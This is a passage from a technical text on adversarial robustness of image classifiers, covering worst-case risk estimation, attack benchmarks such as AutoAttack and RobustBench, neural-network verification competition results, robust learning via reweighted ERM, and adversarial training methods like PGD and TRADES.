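Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled inputs. A search finds errors on 430 of them, including any that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Certificates prove that no allowed perturbation causes an error on another 480, which leaves 90 undecided. The empirical worst-case risk $\hat R_U(h)$ is then at least 43 per cent, and at most 52 per cent if every undecided input has a version that causes an error. The search and the certificates must apply to the same classifier, because errors found in $f$ and smoothing certificates for $g$ don't combine into an interval for the risk of either.

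These 1,000 inputs are only a sample, and the risk on the whole distribution may differ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expectation:

$$\Pr\left[\left|\hat R_U(h)-R_U(h)\right|\geq t\right]\leq2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, the right-hand side is 0.05 when $t\approx0.043$. So with 95 per cent confidence, the true worst-case risk lies between about 38.7 and 56.3 per cent.

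More test data would narrow only part of this interval. With 4,000 inputs, the sampling margin would shrink from 4.3 to about 2.1 points, but about 9 per cent of the inputs would probably still be undecided. Only a stronger search or better certificates can reduce that share, which in this example is slightly larger than the two 4.3-point sampling margins combined.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used these inputs to choose the classifier. If a tester compares 20 networks on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps the best, a margin of 5.8 points holds for all 20 at once.

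### How weak searches made networks look robust

Many published defences were tested with only the search half of this estimate, and their designers often ran the search themselves. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were misleading or of little use to the search. With better searches, they broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

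The one-number network with the flat score shows how this can happen unintentionally. Training that flattens the loss around each training image will make a gradient search fail even if it doesn't remove the bad versions, so the reported accuracy measures how hard the gradients are to follow.

Several simple checks can expose this. If random sampling finds bad versions of inputs where the gradient search found none, the gradients are unreliable, as they are in that example. They are also unreliable if bad versions made for a different network cause more errors than those the search finds on the network itself. If more steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy, the search stopped too early.

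A tester can also check the search by raising the radius until the classifier is certain to fail. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.5, every image can become the same grey, so no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 10 per cent on ten equally common classes. If a search gives 40 per cent there, it has failed, and there is little reason to trust its results at smaller radii. At intermediate radii, the tester can compare the measured risk with the lowest possible risk on the same images, computed from a conflict graph. If the measured risk is lower, the search must have missed perturbations that cause errors.

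AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, made the search more uniform. It combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two use projected gradient ascent and adjust their own step sizes, so the designer of a defence can't weaken them by choosing bad ones. Another looks for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. The fourth randomly changes square patches of the image without using gradients, which helps when the gradients are flat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists AutoAttack's settings as 100 iterations and five restarts, while two other attacks in the same comparison used 30 iterations and a single start.

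RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack on the same images and at the same radii, such as 8/255 for the maximum norm on CIFAR-10. It makes many of the trained networks available so other researchers can attack them again. The leaderboard restricts entries that randomise their answers or have gradients of zero almost everywhere, because a standard attack may greatly overestimate their robustness.

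Standardisation makes results comparable, but failing to find a successful attack still doesn't prove that none exists. A defence can happen to resist these four attacks and still fail against one designed for it. Brau and colleagues give the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 74 per cent, without a certificate. That network's worst-case risk on the images tested is therefore at least 26 per cent, but its exact value is unknown.

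### Certification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares programs that try to settle such questions exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems, many about image classifiers and others about systems such as aircraft controllers.

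The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a projected gradient search and then tries linear bounds, without any branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85 per cent of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, or 27 per cent of the winner's. The organisers count it as taking part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, so some of the difference may come from networks it couldn't handle, but finding errors was still clearly much easier for this simple program than ruling them out.

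For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All figures are percentages. The last column is calculated from the certified and undecided shares, as in the example with 1,000 inputs.

| Images and maximum-norm radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Worst-case risk on the test images |
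|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 27.4 to 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 25.4 to 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 63.2 to 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 64.1 to 65.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 69.8 to 72.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 67.6 to 71.7 |

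At radius 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but this doesn't show that it is more robust, because the wide network has more undecided images. If the same share of undecided images is safe for both networks, the wide one is more robust once that share exceeds about 74 per cent. The undecided images took about 35 days of computing time across the six networks.

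At a radius of 8/255, few images are left undecided, and the problem is the networks themselves. The better of the two certified accuracies is 35.49 per cent, less than half the record accuracy under attack. These figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. A designer currently has to choose between a network that seems robust to the attacks tried so far and one that is provably robust on far fewer images.

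For Euclidean changes, smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Lipschitz networks have improved quickly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certified 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, with 92.7 per cent ordinary accuracy. A 2021 design certified 32.1 per cent, with 74.6 per cent ordinary accuracy. Part of the gain comes from extra training images made by a generative model, which the older network didn't have. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, their two-billion-parameter network reached 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and, when trained for the larger radius, 22.4 per cent at radius 1.

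A Euclidean certificate also covers a maximum-norm ball, but only a small one. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the Euclidean ball's radius must be $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times that of the maximum-norm ball to contain it, so the certificates at 108/255 guarantee robustness to maximum-norm changes of only about 1.95/255. At nearly the same radius, 2/255, bound propagation certified 66.04 per cent of images for the standard network in the table. Bound propagation, which certifies maximum-norm changes directly, therefore has the advantage when those changes are small.

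Attention layers, the main component of transformers, remain a problem for Lipschitz certificates because their outputs can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, but these have fewer than 80,000 parameters and the radius is only 1/255.

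Certificates can also be wrong if the program that issues them has a bug or rounds numbers carelessly. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on one Lipschitz certifier that made it report 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images as robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although more images had adversarial examples within that distance than this figure allows. They also warn that a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius.

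In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst program did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. In the long term, the organisers want to require programs to output a proof with every such claim.

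## Minimising the loss when each input has a short list of versions

When every input has a short list of versions, a tester can compute a classifier's empirical worst-case risk by running the classifier on every version. It is harder for a learner to find a classifier for which this risk is low. Most existing software does ordinary ERM, and often lets the user weight some examples more than others. Feige and colleagues showed that such software is enough if the learner can call it many times.

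An obvious shortcut is to call it once, on a training set that contains every version of every example. If some member of $H$ is right on all of these versions, ERM will find such a classifier, and nothing more is needed to minimise the empirical worst-case risk. If no member is, the shortcut can fail badly, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues showed in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023). In their example, inputs are points on a line and $H$ contains the thresholds. Here it is with 200 training examples, each with 100 versions:

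| Examples | Label | Positions of their versions |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | positive | one at 0, the other 99 at 0.75 |
| 1 | positive | all at 0.75 |
| 99 | negative | all at −0.75 |
| 1 | negative | all at 0 |

Ordinary ERM minimises the number of wrong versions, so it selects a threshold at 0.5, which gets 99 versions wrong, over one at −0.5, which gets 100 wrong. The empirical worst-case risk is the share of examples with at least one wrong version. The 99 errors of the threshold at 0.5 fall on 99 different examples, which gives a risk of 49.5 per cent. The 100 errors of the threshold at −0.5 all fall on one example, so its risk is 0.5 per cent.

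### A game on the sample

Feige and colleagues treat learning as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner chooses a mixture $Q$ of hypotheses from $H$. For each training example $(x_i,y_i)$, the adversary chooses a probability distribution $P_i$ over the versions in $U(x_i)$. The learner's loss is the average probability of an error,

$$L(Q,P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{z\in U(x_i)}P_i(z)\Pr_{h\sim Q}[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

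If the adversary moves second, its best reply puts all of $P_i$ on the version of $x_i$ that the mixture most often gets wrong. The loss is then the mixture's empirical worst-case loss, where the adversary chooses before $h$ is drawn at random. If the learner moves second, the weights on the labelled versions are fixed, and its best reply is the single hypothesis with the lowest weighted error, which ordinary ERM finds.

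The minimax equality says that the order makes no difference:

$$\min_Q\max_P L(Q,P)=\max_P\min_Q L(Q,P)=v.$$

$v$ is the value of the game. It can't exceed the lowest empirical worst-case risk of any single hypothesis in $H$, because a mixture can put all its weight on that hypothesis.

A small example shows why both players need to randomise. Suppose there is one training input with three versions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $H$ contains three hypotheses: $h_a$, which is wrong only on $a$, $h_b$, wrong only on $b$, and $h_c$, wrong only on $c$. If the learner has to name one hypothesis first, the adversary sends the version it gets wrong, and the loss is 1. The loss falls to 0 if the adversary has to name one version first, because the learner can then pick a hypothesis that is right on that version. When both can randomise, either player can make the expected loss 1/3 by choosing among its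 three options with equal probability, whoever moves first.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the equality holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. This game has finitely many options even if $H$ is infinite, because hypotheses that give the same labels to all versions of the sample's inputs count as one option. There are at most $nk$ such versions, so there are at most $2^{nk}$ ways to label them.

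### The reweighting algorithm

The equality suggests a way to find a good mixture with ordinary ERM. The learner simulates an adversary who gradually shifts its weight towards the versions that have caused errors, and replies to it in every round:

1. Give every version of every training example a weight of 1.
2. Within each example, divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. These shares are the adversary's distributions $P_i$ for this round.
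3. Run ERM on all the versions, each with its original's label and its share as its weight. Call the result $h_t$.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that $h_t$ gets wrong by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and leave the other weights alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $T$ rounds. The output is the uniform mixture of $h_1,\dots,h_T$, which classifies each new input with one of them at random.

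The example with three versions uses $\eta=1$. ERM may break ties in any way, and here it picks the alphabetically first hypothesis.

| Round | Weights of $a,b,c$ | Shares | ERM returns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $h_a$ | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | $h_b$ | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | $h_c$ | 1/5 |

After round 3 all three weights are 2, so the shares are equal again and the cycle restarts. Each hypothesis alone has a worst-case loss of 1. The uniform mixture of the three errs on each version with probability 1/3. Their majority vote has a loss of 0 because, for each version, two of the three are correct.

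Like ordinary boosting, this method raises the weight of whatever earlier classifiers got wrong. It differs in step 2, which keeps each example's total weight fixed and only redistributes it among that example's versions. Boosting normalises the weights over the whole training set, so an example that classifiers keep getting wrong can gain more and more influence.

In the example with the two thresholds, every version has a share of 1/100 in the first round. Before dividing by the number of examples, the weighted loss is 0.99 for the threshold at 0.5 and 1 for the one at −0.5, so ERM makes the same mistake as before and picks the threshold at 0.5. With $\eta=0.05$, the weight of each of the 99 versions this threshold gets wrong then grows, which raises its loss to about 1.04 in the next round. The threshold at −0.5 gets all 100 versions of the lone negative wrong, so its loss stays at 1 and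 choosing it leaves the shares unchanged. ERM therefore returns this better threshold in every later round.

### How many rounds it takes

The analysis follows the total weight of one training example, which starts at $k$ if the example has $k$ versions. If $h_t$ is wrong on versions with a combined share $F_t$, the total grows by a factor of $1+\eta F_t$, which is at most $e^{\eta F_t}$. A version that was wrong in $M$ of the $T$ rounds has a weight of $(1+\eta)^M$, and this can't exceed the total:

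$$(1+\eta)^M\leq k\,e^{\eta(F_1+\dots+F_T)}.$$

Now take logarithms, use $\ln(1+\eta)\geq\eta-\eta^2$, and divide by $\eta T$. For the version that was wrong most often, $M/T$ is the mixture's worst-case loss on this example. Averaging over the examples gives

$$(1-\eta)\,\hat\ell\leq\bar F+\frac{\ln k}{\eta T},$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the mixture's empirical worst-case loss and $\bar F$ is the average weighted error of $h_1,\dots,h_T$. Every $h_t$ is a best reply to some choice by the adversary, so its weighted error is at most $v$. Since $\hat\ell\leq1$, choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ gives

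$$\hat\ell\leq v+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

The same calculation proves the minimax equality for this game. The loss $\hat\ell$ is at least the left-hand side of the equality and $\bar F$ is at most the right-hand side, so the two sides differ by at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$, which vanishes as $T$ grows.

To bring the mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the value, $T=4\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are therefore enough. But the guarantee that Feige and colleagues state requires

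$$T\geq\frac{4n\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 examples with 10 versions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 921,000 rounds, while the formula without $n$ gives about 921. If one call to ERM takes a second, 921,000 rounds take almost 11 days and 921 rounds take about 15 minutes.

The extra factor comes from the proof in their appendix, which adds up the losses of the $n$ examples instead of averaging them. The proof then bounds the total over $T$ rounds by $T$, although the total can be as large as $nT$. If the losses are averaged, $n$ cancels. Ahmadi and colleagues give the bound without $n$ and attribute it to the 2015 paper.

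Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) objected in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* that the method's number of ERM calls grows faster than $k$. That count multiplies $\ln k$ by the sample size $n$, which itself grows with $k$. Without the factor $n$, the number of calls grows only with $\ln k$, so this part of the objection no longer applies.

A learner may need fewer than 921 rounds. If $v$ is small, a larger $\eta$ is better, because $\eta$ adds to the bound only in proportion to the mixture's loss. With $v=0.05$ and $k=10$, setting $\eta=1/3$ brings the loss below 0.15 in 140 rounds.

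The learner can also stop early without knowing $v$. The weighted error of any $h_t$ is a lower bound on $v$, and the empirical worst-case loss of the mixture so far is an upper bound. Once these bounds are within $\varepsilon$, further rounds can't reduce the loss by more than $\varepsilon$. In the example with three versions, the highest weighted error and the mixture's loss after three rounds are both 1/3, so the mixture is exactly optimal. The general formula gives about 440 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

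All of this concerns the training sample. How well the mixture does on new inputs depends on the number of training examples, and running more rounds can't make up for having too few.

### From a random choice to one classifier

The guarantee applies to the random mixture, and a majority vote of the same hypotheses can have a higher or lower loss. For example, if each of three hypotheses is right about a different one of an input's three versions and wrong about the other two, the mixture has a loss of 2/3 and the majority vote has a loss of 1.

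The vote's loss is never more than twice the mixture's, but a small loss for the vote doesn't guarantee a small one for the mixture. Attias points out in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory* (2024) that a vote can be right about every version while the mixture is wrong almost half the time. This is one reason to keep the two kinds of guarantee separate when comparing results.

Ahmadi and colleagues needed a single classifier for PatchCleanser, a defence against adversarial patches. An attacker can paint a patch in practically unlimited ways, but the defence only needs a short list of masked versions of the image. It covers parts of the image with blank masks, placed so that at least one mask position hides the patch completely. For each position of a first mask, it tries every position of a second mask, and it accepts an answer if the classifier gives the same one each time.

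Suppose the classifier is right about the unpatched image under every pair of masks. When the first mask hides the patch, all the answers are correct. When it doesn't, some position of the second mask hides the patch and produces the correct answer, so the answers can't all agree on a wrong label. The learner therefore only needs a classifier that is correct under the masks. With 36 mask positions, for example, there are 666 ways to place one or two masks.

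This argument needs one classifier that is right about all the masked images at once, and a mixture that is usually right about each of them is not enough. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore take the majority vote after $32\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Given enough examples, they prove that its worst-case risk is at most

$$2\min_{h\in H}R_U(h)+\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 comes from replacing the mixture with its vote. The guarantee is still useful if the best member of $H$ has a worst-case risk of 2 per cent, but it is weak at 30 per cent.

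For 666 masked versions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 21,000 rounds, and each round would require training a new image classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues don't recommend this for neural networks. They present the result as a proof of concept and doubt that networks with such large capacity would benefit from boosting.

### What the fitting step requires

The algorithm can't run faster than the ERM it calls. ERM is fast for some classes, such as thresholds on one feature, where a program can sort the versions and try every cutoff between neighbours. For linear classifiers on many features, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so practical software minimises a smooth substitute for the error count.

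An approximate fitting step still gives a guarantee if we know a bound on its error. If every $h_t$ has a weighted error within $\alpha$ of the best possible, then $\bar F$ is at most $v+\alpha$, and the final guarantee worsens by $\alpha$ regardless of the number of rounds.

Montasser and colleagues require even less in the realizable case. Their method works with any ordinary learner that, given enough examples, reaches an error below 1/3 on any distribution. They run a form of boosting on the full list of versions. After about $112\ln(nk)$ rounds, every version has been classified correctly in at least 5/9 of the rounds, so a majority vote makes no errors on the list. For 1,000 examples with 10 versions each, that is about 1,030 rounds. This guarantee covers only the sample, so they add a second layer of boosting to obtain one for new inputs.

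Attias and colleagues extended the reweighting algorithm to more than two labels and to regression, where the learner predicts a number. Only the update changes. If $\ell_t(z)$ is the loss of $h_t$ on version $z$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, step 4 multiplies the weight of $z$ by

$$1+\eta\,\ell_t(z).$$

With several labels, the loss is still 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, and the mixture gives each label a probability. In regression, the loss is the absolute or squared difference between the prediction and the true value, so versions that cause larger errors gain more weight. The bound on the number of rounds stays the same, because $1+\eta\ell\geq(1+\eta)^{\ell}$ when the loss $\ell$ is between 0 and 1. The corrected journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022), revised the sample sizes but kept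 this algorithm.

Regression is in some ways the more convenient case. With linear predictors and squared loss, the fitting step is weighted least squares, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. The learner also doesn't have to randomise or accept a factor of 2, because it can output the average of all the predictions. If the true value is 0.5, and half the hypotheses predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7, the mixture has an absolute loss of 0.2 and the average has none. The average never does worse than the mixture under absolute or squared loss, because both are convex.

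### When the list is too long

The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list. For ten-word messages with about a million versions each, the formula gives roughly 5,500 rounds at $\varepsilon=0.1$. But each round takes a lot of computation, because with 1,000 such messages ERM has to fit a billion weighted versions.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph with about $10^{3780}$ versions, the formula gives 3.5 million rounds, but no computer could carry out even one of them as described. The learner can avoid storing the weights by running the earlier hypotheses on a version whenever it needs that version's weight. But it still has to find the versions with large weights, which are the ones that many of those hypotheses get wrong. This resembles a tester's search for bad versions against a single network, except that it has to succeed against a collection of classifiers.

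A random sample of the versions can't replace the full list, because it may miss a bad version. Suppose one version in a million is bad and every hypothesis so far has got it wrong. With the full list and $\eta=0.05$, that version's weight takes about 283 rounds to equal the combined weight of all the others, but it never grows if the algorithm uses a sample that leaves the version out.

An infinite set makes this worse. The weights can't all start at 1, because their sum would be infinite. If they are instead spread evenly over a ball, each point has a share of zero, which multiplying can't increase. The bound doesn't help either, because $\ln k$ is infinite.

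A cleverer way of calling an ordinary learner can't remove the dependence on $k$ in general. Montasser and colleagues constructed problems in which any method that relies on such a learner needs at least

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}$$

calls, even if it knows every perturbation set, unless its sample is enormous. For a million versions and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is only five calls, so the lower bound doesn't show that long lists are expensive. It does rule out a general method of this kind whose number of calls stays fixed as the lists grow.

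The difficulty is computational, since the sample sizes that Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser proved don't grow with the lists. Montasser's method assumes a procedure for robust ERM. When each input has a short list of versions and the class has a perfect member, one call to ordinary ERM on all the versions does this. When the versions are all the points in a ball around an image, the learner has to search for bad ones while it trains.

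## Training neural networks on their worst-case inputs

Adversarial training searches for one bad version of each training image, updates the network on the versions it has found, and then searches again, because the update changes which versions are bad. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. On a training sample, the aim is

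$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\ell_\theta(z,y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $\ell_\theta$ is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. If $\ell_\theta$ counted errors and a program could solve both problems exactly, this would be robust ERM. In practice a gradient search replaces the exact maximum, and small downhill steps in $\theta$ replace the exact minimum.

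### The training loop

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball and run a few steps of PGD, with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, using the original labels, and move the weights a small step against it.
4. Throw the perturbed images away and take the next batch.

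On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 and seven search steps of 2/255 each. A search step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as long as usual. They used only one random start per image, because an image gets a new start each time it comes up.

A search with a single step of size $r$ takes less computation but can fail completely. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 test images for the larger of the two networks.

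| Training | Unperturbed | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On one-step versions | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On seven-step versions | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network in the middle row does better on attacked images than on untouched ones. The one-step attack uses the true label to compute its changes, and these vary so little that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label from them. A tester who tried only the one-step attack would have judged this network the most robust of the three.

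Mądry and colleagues tested whether seven steps were enough by running the search from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has limits even in their own results. On MNIST at radius 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent against 40 steps and one start to 89.3 per cent against 100 steps and 20 starts.

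Network size also affects the results of adversarial training. Small networks that classify well after ordinary training may give every image the same label when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, a network with layers ten times as wide had 87.3 per cent ordinary accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 79.4 per cent for the narrower one, and its accuracy under the 20-step attack was about two points higher.

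The researchers could partly see what the MNIST network had learned. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer still did anything, and each had become a threshold that sets every pixel below some brightness to zero, so a small change to a black pixel has no effect. But when the researchers built such thresholds into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test image.

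### Why the gradient at the worst version is usually right

Step 3 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although changing the weights may also change which version is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies this when there is a single worst version $z^*$. Write $M(\theta)$ for the loss on the worst version of one training input. Then, if the loss is smooth in the weights,

$$\nabla M(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(z^*,y).$$

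The reason is simple for a short list of versions. If the worst version has a loss of 2.0 and the next has 1.9, a small enough change in the weights leaves the same version worst, so near $\theta$ the function $M$ equals the loss on that version.

Ties are harder. If $Z^*$ is the set of all versions that share the highest loss, the rate at which $M$ changes when the weights move in direction $h$ is

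$$M'(\theta;h)=\max_{z\in Z^*}\,h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta(z,y).$$

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one worst version lowers $M$. Their proof sets $h$ to that gradient and correctly shows that $M$ rises in this direction. But it doesn't follow that $M$ falls in the opposite direction, because a different version may give the maximum there.

Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbed versions of an input tie for the highest loss, with gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient lowers the first version's loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second's by $\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises by $\eta$. A step against the second gradient also raises the worst-case loss by $\eta$. But lowering only the second weight reduces both losses. This is a step against $(0,1)$, which is one third of the first gradient plus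 two thirds of the second.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample of this kind, where the loss rises whatever the learning rate. Ties matter because training tends to produce them, as lowering the highest loss eventually brings it level with the next. Their alternative method looks for a direction that lowers the loss on several bad versions at once. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals. This suggests that the flaw in the proof matters less in practice than one might fear, though the researchers say current theory can't explain the result.

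A poor search for the worst perturbed version can even stop training. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with one weight $\theta$, one input at 0 whose correct output is 0, and perturbed versions $z$ between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is $\max(\theta z,0)^2$. At $\theta=1$ the worst version is $z=1$, where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2, and a step of 0.1 times the gradient reduces the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.64. If the search starts at $z=0$, it stays there because the gradient with respect to $z$ is zero. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero, so training stops with the worst-case loss still at 1. A random start fails in the same way half the time, though a new random start in the next round will probably fix this.

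Mądry and colleagues partly defend imperfect searches. If the search finds only a local maximum, that point is still the worst version of the input within some smaller region, and the theorem applies to an adversary confined to that region. The update then helps correct an error the network really has. This argument guarantees nothing about the rest of the ball, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search.

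### Separating accuracy from stability

Training only on perturbed images combines the goals of labeling the original image correctly and giving nearby images the same label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues separated these goals in a method called TRADES (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2019), which uses one loss term for the ordinary risk and another for the risk added by the adversary.

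With labels $+1$ and $-1$, let the network produce a score $f(x)$ and answer $+1$ when it is positive. For a decreasing loss $\phi$, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(y f(x)\right)+\max_{z\in U(x)}\phi\left(\frac{f(x)f(z)}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

If some perturbed version $z$ of an input $x$ flips the sign of the score, the product $f(x)f(z)$ is negative. The second term is then at least $\phi(0)$, so when $\phi(0)\geq1$ it is an upper bound on the share of inputs whose answer an adversary can change. A smaller $\lambda$ gives stability more weight.

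For several labels, the usual form compares the probabilities $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ that the network assigns before and after the change, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. With one of the two possible orderings of $p(x)$ and $p(z)$, the loss on an example is

$$-\ln p_y(x)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{z\in U(x)}\sum_j p_j(x)\ln\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(z)}.$$

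The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose there are two labels, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the worst version. The loss under plain adversarial training is $-\ln 0.6\approx0.51$. The TRADES loss with $1/\lambda=6$ includes about 0.11 for accuracy and 1.36 for instability, even though the network classifies both images correctly.

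The search has to start slightly away from $x$, because the divergence and its gradient are zero at $x$. The stability term does not use the label, so a learner can compute it on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for a network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm radius of 0.031, with these accuracies in per cent:

| $1/\lambda$ | Unperturbed | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
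| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. With a larger network and $1/\lambda=6$, TRADES reached 56.61 per cent accuracy under this attack and 84.92 per cent ordinary accuracy, compared with 47.04 and 87.30 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network. With $1/\lambda=1$, TRADES was ahead on both measures, at 49.14 and 88.64 per cent.

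### When a low loss hides errors

Both methods minimise a smooth surrogate for the number of errors. In ordinary learning this is fairly safe, but when an adversary can perturb the inputs, minimising the surrogate may no longer minimise the number of errors.

Suppose all employees work between 39 and 41 hours, and a coin toss decides whether each one deserves a bonus, regardless of hours. The manager can misstate hours by up to 2, so any of these records can become any other. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a worst-case risk of 1/2, and no classifier can do better. Suppose instead that a network gives a score of 0.01 to records of at least 40 hours and $-0.01$ to the rest. The manager can make it wrong about everyone by reporting fewer than 40 hours for deserving employees and at least 40 for the others.

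The table shows the worst-case value of the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha)=\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is cross-entropy for two labels. The lowest possible worst-case value here is about 0.693.

| Score | Worst-case logistic loss | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every record | 0.724 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 for every record | 0.693 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 from 40 hours, −0.01 below | 0.698 | 1 |

The network that is always wrong has a lower loss than the first constant classifier. If we shrink its scores from 0.01 towards zero, the loss approaches the minimum while the risk stays at 1. More data or a better search can't fix this, because the calculation already uses the whole distribution and the true worst version of each input.

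Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, work through a general form of this example, adapted from Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. A loss is consistent if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the risk of error to its minimum as well, for every distribution. This is a statement about all possible classifiers, with no restriction to a class $H$. Let

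$$C(\eta)=\inf_\alpha\left[\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)\right]$$

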